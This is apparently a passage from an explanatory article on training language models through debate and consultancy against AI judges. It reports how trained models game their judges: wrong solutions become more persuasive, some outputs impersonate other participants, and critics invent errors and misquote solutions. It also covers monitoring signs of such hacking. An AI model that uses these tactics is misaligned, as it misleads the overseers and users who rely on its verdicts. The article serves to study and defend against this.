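Suppose that A is true, and that the judge gives A a probability of 0.8 after hearing the consultant for A, and B a probability of 0.6 after hearing the consultant for B. In single consultancy, the judge believes whichever consultant it hears, so it is right half of the time. Combining the two scores gives A a probability of 0.6, so the judge chooses correctly. This cancels any general tendency to trust or distrust consultants, and the judge can pick the answer with the stronger case even when both sound convincing. Combining the scores improved the result by 4 points.

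Double consultancy uses the same trained consultants, so its further gain of 3 points comes from the judge comparing the two cases directly. For instance, the judge may notice that a quotation supporting A undermines a claim made for B.

The remaining 2-point difference between double consultancy and debate could have two sources. Debaters can reply to each other in the second turn, and they were also trained with a different reward. Both rewards were based on the judge's confidence, but the judge read a consultant's speech alone and a debater's speech alongside an opposing one.

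So 7 points of debate's 9-point lead over single consultancy don't require the two sides to interact. A developer who can generate two speeches per question could use double consultancy, which does only slightly worse than debate.

Debate and double consultancy were nearly equal on easy questions, but debate was ahead by 3.7 points on hard questions, where a lead matters most. Hard questions are those on which the debater itself preferred the wrong answer, and debate still led the judge to the right one about two thirds of the time. The debater had learned to defend answers rather than choose them, so its choices are only a rough guide to what it could work out.

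### Did the debaters learn to inform?

Arnesen and colleagues counted quotations to see how the speeches had changed, since a rise in accuracy doesn't show this. The fully trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the starting model's. The consultant's contained 70% fewer, although this trend varied so much that it was barely significant. The consultant also became repetitive. By the end of training, 98% of the material quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first, even though its prompt asked for new material.

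Quoting more of the story should usually help the true side, as in Khan and colleagues' best-of-N debates, so the extra quoting is a plausible reason for the rise in accuracy. In Anthropic's debates, the amount of quotation stayed roughly constant during training and accuracy did not clearly rise with the debaters' strength, which would also fit this explanation. Many other things differed between the experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive.

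A debater can quote more without giving better evidence, because the quotations may be irrelevant or taken out of context. In preliminary experiments with other debaters, the same researchers gave GPT-4-Turbo only the quotations from a speech and asked which answer they supported. It identified the speaker's side between 59% and 72% of the time. It did slightly better with quotations from the model trained with DPO, but the researchers considered the difference too small to emphasise.

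The researchers next tested whether the speeches would persuade a judge that had played no part in training. They had GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, judge the same checkpoints. They then calculated the correlation between the checkpoints' win rates under the two judges, which was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants.

If a model learns a trick that works only on its own judge, its win rate should rise with that judge and not with another. A relevant quotation should persuade both. The near-perfect correlation for debaters suggests that they learned something generally persuasive, while the consultants seem to have picked up some habits that suited one judge.

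The contrast is probably less stark than it looks. The consultants' win rates covered a narrower range, from 36% to about 50%, and random error lowers a correlation more when the true values vary less. Suppose the true win rates had a standard deviation of 12 points among debaters and 4 among consultants, and the random error in each measurement had a standard deviation of 3 points. The expected correlations would then be 0.94 and 0.64, even if both kinds of speech worked equally well on the new judge.

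The correlations also don't directly measure truth. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo come from the same company and may share weaknesses, so an empty but effective phrase could persuade both. The transfer test is good evidence against tricks that exploit a single judge, but much weaker evidence against tricks that work on language models in general. The case that the arguments are informative also rests on the quotations and the rise in accuracy.

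### The small role of rebuttal

Irving and colleagues expected debate to work because each debater would expose the other's errors. To test how much this contributed, Arnesen and colleagues trained more models for one-turn debates, in which neither debater can reply to the other. The judge was as accurate after these debates as after two-turn ones, so neither the rebuttals nor the extra evidence that a second turn allows seems to have helped.

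Either the debaters wrote poor rebuttals or the judge made little use of them, but the experiment doesn't show which. The finished debates contain passages that look like refutation. In the debate about the travelling family, for example, one side objects that the grandfather's remark about money is a personal grievance and not the purpose of the journey. A judge that can't read the story can't easily tell whether this objection is fair.

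The one-turn experiments also help explain the last 2 points in the table. With a single turn, a debate and a double consultancy look the same to the judge, so only the speakers' training differs. At first the judge was equally accurate with both. From halfway through training, it was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was significant for all but the final consultancy checkpoint.

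This suggests that an opponent can be useful during training even if it never rebuts anything. A judge may give a confident but unsupported claim a high score when reading it alone and a lower one when reading it beside a speech full of quotations. The debater then has a reason to find its own quotations, whereas the consultant can keep making the unsupported claim.

The evidence for this effect is not entirely consistent. The preliminary experiments, which also used single-turn debates, showed no significant difference between debate and double consultancy. But the researchers had used DPO to train only one of the four debater models in those experiments, and the others had no comparable chance to learn from an opponent's presence.

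Judge accuracy rose with the debaters' skill in Arnesen and colleagues' single-turn debates too, so the single-turn format probably doesn't explain why Anthropic found no clear link between the two.

### Limits of the evidence

In the reading task, persuasion depends unusually heavily on evidence, because quoting verified lines from the hidden story is one of the best ways to win. A debater arguing about a proof or a policy has no equivalent set of verified facts, and might find it easier to improve its rhetoric than its evidence. Reedi and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with persuasiveness, but they used QuALITY stories too, so their result doesn't show that the pattern extends to other tasks.

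The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, had less access to the story than the debater, Llama 3 8B, but was otherwise far more capable. A small model may be too weak to find the judge's blind spots. It may also be too weak to write good rebuttals, so the finding that rebuttal had little effect might not hold for stronger debaters.

The judge had blind spots before the researchers fine-tuned it. In preliminary experiments, they added a sentence restating the question and the false answer to the beginning and end of speeches defending that answer. This alone raised the ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge's error rate by 10 percentage points. Fine-tuning removed that weakness, but the researchers already knew to test for it. Two rounds of training with a small model are a fairly limited search for weaknesses that nobody has thought of.

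Stronger debaters might also win with obfuscated arguments, which are long, complicated chains of reasoning that contain an error somewhere but that an honest opponent cannot refute briefly. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't rule this out. Two short speeches about a story leave little room for such arguments.

Even a larger gain in judge accuracy would meet only part of the original aim. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, one of Arnesen's co-authors, pointed out that the judge had become more accurate but that the goal is to make the trained models themselves more accurate. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues pursued that goal. They had the model write its own solution, replaced DPO with full reinforcement learning, and measured whether the solutions improved.

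## Training a proposer and a critic with reinforcement learning

A proposer can raise the judge's confidence by solving more problems or by making its wrong solutions more convincing. Training without a critic shows how much the proposer can raise confidence in the second way.

### Training without an opponent

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K's grade-school math problems. Each model wrote four answers to each question, then judged its own answers without seeing the answer key. These verdicts determined the preference pairs for DPO. Zhou used the key only to measure the results.

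After two rounds, the judge's pass rate for the 4-billion-parameter model had risen from 0.72 to 0.94 on 1,319 test questions, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. A more lenient judge could have caused this, so Zhou also had the original, untrained model judge a sample of the answers. That model accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after it, which shows that the wrong answers had become more convincing.

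The gap between pass rate and accuracy has a ceiling. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, TPR the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

pass rate − a = (1 − a) × FPR − a × (1 − TPR).

The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, where it equals 1 − a, with a being the proposer's accuracy. A proposer that makes many mistakes therefore has much more room to hack the judge. At an accuracy of 0.20, the maximum gap is 0.80, and the observed gap was 0.74. When the model could reason before answering, it started at an accuracy of 0.84 and the gap reached only 0.09.

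Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy far below its real ability by making it answer in a short fixed format without reasoning first. In the same set-up, even a reward based on the answer key raised accuracy by only three points, so the flat accuracy is weak evidence about judge rewards. The rising pass rate is better evidence, because the answer-key reward did not produce it.

Adding judges gave limited protection against wrong answers. Zhou rescored the answers with judges from three model families and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. After training, this panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the run with the lowest rate and 65% on average across three runs. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%. Acceptance by a larger judge not used in training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

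When the judge had to commit to its own answer before comparing it with the model's, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when a prompt merely told it to recompute the solution. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems. In a test on programming problems, committing first made a weaker judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Debate is meant for problems the judge can't solve, where the critic has to provide the independent check.

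### A better proposer and a less accurate judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer and a critic together on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. Qwen3-30B played both roles, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B judged. In the short version of the debate, the proposer gave a solution and the critic replied. The long version added a rebuttal and a closing statement by the critic.

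For comparison, the researchers trained one proposer by consultancy, with no critic, and another directly on the correct answers. The second method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), needs an answer key and gives a rough estimate of what a perfect judge could achieve.

Proposer accuracy rose in every run. Both debate versions reached higher accuracy than consultancy and lower accuracy than RLVR, as the researchers had expected. With a copy of Qwen3-30B as the judge, the results of the four methods were hard to tell apart. That judge could classify the solutions almost perfectly from the start, so a critic could do little to improve its judgments.

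The weak judge's accuracy in the long debates fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it contained an error. In the long debates, it sometimes approved the solution at first and attacked it only in the closing statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly with the stronger judge.

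Wells and colleagues blame the game's rules, which reward the critic only for rejections, whether or not they are honest, and let it speak last. Critics without this training seldom invent objections. Elasky and colleagues found that they did so in 0.8% to 1.7% of cases on logic puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% on programming problems.

The researchers present their accuracy results as early signs of promise, not as proof that debate beats consultancy. The published curves come from one random seed and one dataset. The team had also put more work into the debate prompts than into the consultancy prompts and had not yet tried a critic that doesn't learn. The evidence of judge hacking is stronger, since it appeared with both judges and is obvious in the transcripts.

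### Learning from a judge that is often wrong

The proposer kept improving even though the judge rejected its correct work, because the training algorithm uses relative rewards. For each problem, the program draws several solutions, often eight, and subtracts their average reward from each one's reward. Training makes solutions above the average more likely. A judge that rejects nearly everything also lowers the average, so a correct solution still gains if the judge rejects it a little less often than the wrong ones.

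Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out when this is enough. They define

J = TPR − FPR,

the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions. If the algorithm also divides the rewards by their standard deviation σ, correct solutions have an average advantage of J/σ over wrong ones. In their model, accuracy rises whenever J is positive and falls whenever it is negative. Random errors that leave J positive slow the learning but don't change where it ends.

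As in the OpenTrust example, a judge's accuracy poorly predicts what the proposer will learn. If half of the solutions are correct, a harsh judge that accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones gives the right verdict only 57.5% of the time, but J is 0.15 and the proposer improves. If 90% of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts 70% of correct solutions and 80% of wrong ones is right 65% of the time, but J is −0.10 and the proposer gets worse.

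However, the harsh judge accepts 12.5% of solutions overall, so it will reject all eight attempts at a problem about a third of the time. If its verdict is a plain yes or no, all eight attempts then get the same reward, and the proposer gets no training signal from them.

Experiments with artificial errors in the rewards support the theory. Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python programs and found that accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak score of 0.892 on unit tests when 5% of the rewards for correct programs and 5% of those for incorrect programs were wrong. The peak was 0.869 when both error rates were 30%.

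In both experiments the errors were random, so the model could not learn to cause them. A real judge's errors follow patterns. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of correct solutions, 10% of ordinary wrong ones and 90% of rare, very persuasive wrong ones. At the start, 50% of the proposer's solutions are correct, 49% are ordinary wrong ones and 1% are persuasive wrong ones. J is then about 0.58, which looks good. The table applies the earlier formula for the best model under a drift penalty β, with the acceptance rate as the reward. A smaller β allows more training pressure.

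| Training pressure | Average reward | Proposer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 50% |
| β = 0.2 | 0.68 | 91% |
| β = 0.05 | 0.80 | 48% |
| β = 0.033 | 0.88 | 11% |

The reward rises throughout training. Accuracy also rises at first, because correct solutions replace ordinary wrong ones, but then persuasive wrong solutions, which started out rare, become more common than correct ones.

A critic prevents this if it makes the judge accept persuasive wrong solutions less often than correct ones, even if it also attacks correct solutions unfairly. For example, if its attacks lower acceptance from 70% to 30% for correct solutions and from 90% to 10% for persuasive wrong ones, training will favour correct solutions even though the judge now rejects most of them. Something like this probably happened in Wells and colleagues' experiment, though they did not compare acceptance rates for different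 kinds of wrong solution.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton and colleagues ran a larger experiment at Google DeepMind, published in August 2026. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model argued before a frozen Flash Lite judge, whose eight votes set the rewards. The experiment used unpublished mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

The proposer and critic shared one set of weights but had different prompts, and each could reason privately before writing. For each problem, the program picked one turn to train. It generated the earlier turns once, sampled several versions of the chosen turn, and continued the debate from each one to a verdict. In debates with one critique, about half of each batch trained the proposer and half trained the critic. The researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

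Without a critic, the model got better at mathematics and then worse, while its reward kept rising (see the table above). By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated another participant, and later nearly all did. It also relied on an authoritative tone and unproved shortcuts, and sometimes declared the problem flawed.

In one published example, a boss places nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The model assumed that letter 9 was always the first one typed after lunch and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon. Much of the model's solution consisted of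 assurances that its reasoning was sound. The judge restated the argument and accepted it.

With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly, reached a higher peak and then stayed there. In another published example, the model claimed a minimum value for an expression in three positive numbers. The critic correctly pointed out that no three positive numbers produce that value, and the judge rejected the solution. At other times the critic quibbled over ambiguous wording, which occasionally won it a few votes but rarely a majority.

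By default, the researchers prompted the critic to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. Prompting it to attack led to the same behaviour. The reward also overrode the proposer's instructions. When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, its accuracy still rose to about the usual peak during training, because solving the problem was the easier way to win votes. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a model that had learned a habit of deceiving might not drop it as easily.

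### How the judge held up

To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth. Let TP be the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts and FN the number that it rejects. Let FP be the number of wrong solutions that it accepts and TN the number that it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

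The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge, about 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong. Its numerator is J times the number of correct solutions times the number of wrong solutions, so the MCC and J always have the same sign.

The table shows three invented judges of the same 100 solutions, 70 of them correct.

| Judge | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Judge accuracy | MCC |
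|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 87% | 0.69 |
| Swayed by the proposer | 68 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 74% | 0.29 |
| Swayed by the critic | 20 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 49% | 0.28 |

The MCC falls by about the same amount whether the judge becomes too lenient or too strict, but the reward does not show this. The proposer's acceptance rate starts at 69% and rises to 92% with the lenient judge or falls to 21% with the strict one.

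Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC as reward hacking. In their experiment, MCC fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one. The judge's replies also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial when there was no critic, whereas the judge kept working through the solution step by step when there was one.

### What the 45% figure means

The researchers summarise the gain in proposer accuracy as the share of a performance gap that debate closed. At its best point in training, accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with RLVR. Debate therefore gained 2.1 points out of a possible 4.7:

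(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45.

This share is sensitive to small errors. It would fall to about 23% if debate's peak were at its lower 95% limit of 73.7%, and rise to about 65% if the RLVR figure were at its lower limit of 75.9%. The RLVR figure comes from a single run, while the others pool three or four. Kenton and colleagues give a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is the higher one, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

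Steady accuracy after the peak matters more than the two-point difference. An experimenter with an answer key can stop training when accuracy peaks, but a developer without one can't tell when that is. If the method's accuracy later collapses, the developer may end up with a worse model than the one they started with.

Another result may explain why hacking spreads so easily. Under RLVR, the model got much higher rewards on its training problems than on new ones. Under a judge's reward, this difference was small, and it stayed fairly small when the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems. They think this is because a judge's weaknesses are similar from problem to problem, while mathematical skill is more specific. If so, even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach the model a habit it uses everywhere.

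### Limiting the critic

In preliminary debate runs with no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured verbose text. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. They think the critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible objection.

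The remedy was a word limit for the critic. The prompt stated the limit, and the critic was penalized in proportion to how far it went over. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar accuracy. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy held steady. The limit did not apply to the critic's private reasoning, so it could still search for errors at length.

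The researchers believe that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. Their 150-word limit on critiques keeps out long, empty attacks, but they acknowledge that it also keeps out long, valid ones. A subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, and a critic that can't explain it can't stop the judge from rewarding it.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models in prover-estimator debate, in which one player breaks an argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true. The players exploited weaknesses in the estimates or settled into exchanges that carried no information. The original case for debate depends on how the players behave in equilibrium, and this result suggests that gradient-based training may not reach that equilibrium.

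Even with the limit, DeepMind's critics used capital letters, bold type and claims of catastrophic error. The researchers consider a lying critic acceptable if the proposer learns to write correct solutions, because a developer would keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. Their argument would be more convincing if separate models played the two roles. Here the same model learned both to solve problems and to make misleading accusations, and the experiment did not test whether training it to mislead affected its behavior in other uses.

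### Extra turns and other remedies

A rebuttal from the proposer made no difference with the ordinary judge, whose performance was already stable. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem alone. The weakened judge's MCC and the proposer's accuracy held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with only a critique, and worst with neither. With both turns, the proposer's accuracy was nearly the same as with the ordinary judge and only a critique.

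The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the ordinary judge's but declined at about the same rate. The researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level. This agrees with Rad and colleagues' analysis, in which a judge with a small but positive J slows training but doesn't make it useless.

With the weakened judge, the critic often bluffed by misquoting the solution or inventing errors, and the proposer answered with emphatic, accusatory rebuttals. The proposer's accuracy still improved, so debate training can improve a proposer even when the arguments in the debate are poor.

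Four other ideas failed:

- Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred led to faster hacking than scoring one solution at a time. The judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.
- Making the proposer write short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.
- Allowing draws did no better than having no critic.
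- Using a critic that did not learn also did no better than having no critic.

The researchers concluded from the last of these that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiment, an unoptimised critic did about as well as an optimised one. The two results are compatible if a fixed critic can handle the solutions a model already writes but not the new ones it learns to write during training. However, the tests of draws and fixed critics were preliminary, and Kenton and colleagues give few details.

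Another experiment tested whether a critic can learn to help the judge when honesty is rewarded. The proposer was frozen, and the critic's reward used the answer key. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for bringing the frozen judge to the right verdict improved only slowly. The difficulty therefore lies in persuading the judge. Its votes may be too noisy for the critic to learn from, or it may change its verdict too rarely.

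### Why the two studies read differently

Wells and colleagues emphasise that debate training misled their judge, and Kenton and colleagues emphasise that it protected theirs, but the experiments differed in many ways.

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting skill | Near the ceiling for the dataset | Slightly below the judge's 66% |
| Problems | Harder part of an older public set | Difficult unpublished set |
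| Limit on critiques | 768 tokens, including for other turns | 50 to 150 words |
| Critic's last word | Yes, in both versions | Yes, unless there is a rebuttal |
| Main measure of success | Proposer accuracy | Judge's MCC and lasting proposer accuracy |

Kenton and colleagues point to the model's skill before training. They think Qwen3-30B had so nearly mastered its problems that Wells and colleagues had to limit the length of its reasoning to hold it back. When nearly all solutions are correct, the critic has few real errors to find, so it can usually win only by attacking correct solutions. On harder problems, it can also win by finding mistakes.

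The difficulty of the problems may explain why training without a critic went well in one study and badly in the other. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model against several language-model judges, on either hard or easy problems. Across 12 matched pairs of runs, the model learned to exploit the judge in seven of the runs on hard problems and none of the runs on easy ones. If the judge accepts one of eight attempts, that attempt gets an advantage of about 2.5. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted attempt gets about 0.5. On a hard problem, an attempt that tricks the judge is often the only one rewarded, so training strengthens the trick quickly. Lyu and colleagues planted the tricks in the model beforehand, and their judges could see a reference answer, so the result may not apply fully to debate.

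Their study also suggests a way to predict which trick a model will exploit first. Before training, they measured how often the model produced each planted trick and how often the judge accepted it. The product of the two rates identified the first trick exploited in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's acceptance rate alone did so in only six. A serious weakness in the judge is therefore less urgent if the model almost never produces the trick that exploits it, although the test can't cover tricks that nobody has thought to measure.

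The limits on critique length surely matter, since Wells and colleagues' 768 tokens allow roughly 570 words, almost four times DeepMind's loosest limit. But they can't explain the whole difference in results, because proposer accuracy collapsed when DeepMind's critics had no limit, while Wells and colleagues' proposer kept improving against a critic that was misleading the judge. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which may have helped their proposer keep improving because it produced fewer wrong solutions for the judge to reward.

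Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Both studies are encouraging about the proposer's accuracy, but Wells and colleagues' result is a failure if the judge's accuracy is the measure. A developer who only wants a better proposer can tolerate a judge that is too strict, but anyone who plans to rely on the judge's verdicts after training can't.

### Signs that the judge is failing

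The clearest warning sign is a reward that keeps rising while accuracy on a labelled sample falls. Experts can usually check a few hundred examples even when a task has no answer key. A small fall at one checkpoint could be chance, but a steady fall over several is a reason to stop training. In debate, the proposer's reward is less informative because the critic improves too, so Kenton and colleagues also matched players from different stages of training. Their proposer stopped improving against earlier critics after about 40% of training, and the critic stopped improving sooner.

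The labelled sample should also show how often the judge rejects correct solutions. Wells and colleagues used this rate to detect the problem with their critic while proposer accuracy was still rising. They would have missed it if they had looked only for wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

The length of the judge's reasoning is easy to track and needs no labels. In DeepMind's runs without a critic, the judge's replies got shorter as the hacking got worse. But length alone is not a reliable sign of hacking, because the weakened judge's replies got shorter in every version, including those in which accuracy held up best. Reading a sample of the replies will show whether the judge still checks the steps or merely repeats the solution.

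Judges not used in training can provide another check. Arnesen and colleagues, for example, tested whether their debaters also persuaded GPT-4o. Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger outside judge as a stand-in for the truth on tasks with no clear answer. It is a warning sign if the outside judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise.

Agreement between the two is much less reassuring. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models against small judges that had learned to imitate a much larger one. When the small judges gave their scores immediately, the larger judge's scores eventually fell, as one would hope. When the small judges reasoned first, both sets of scores rose together, because the models had found a formula for answers that fooled the larger judge too. It also fooled GPT-4.1,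 which came from a different developer than the small judges and had no role in the training.
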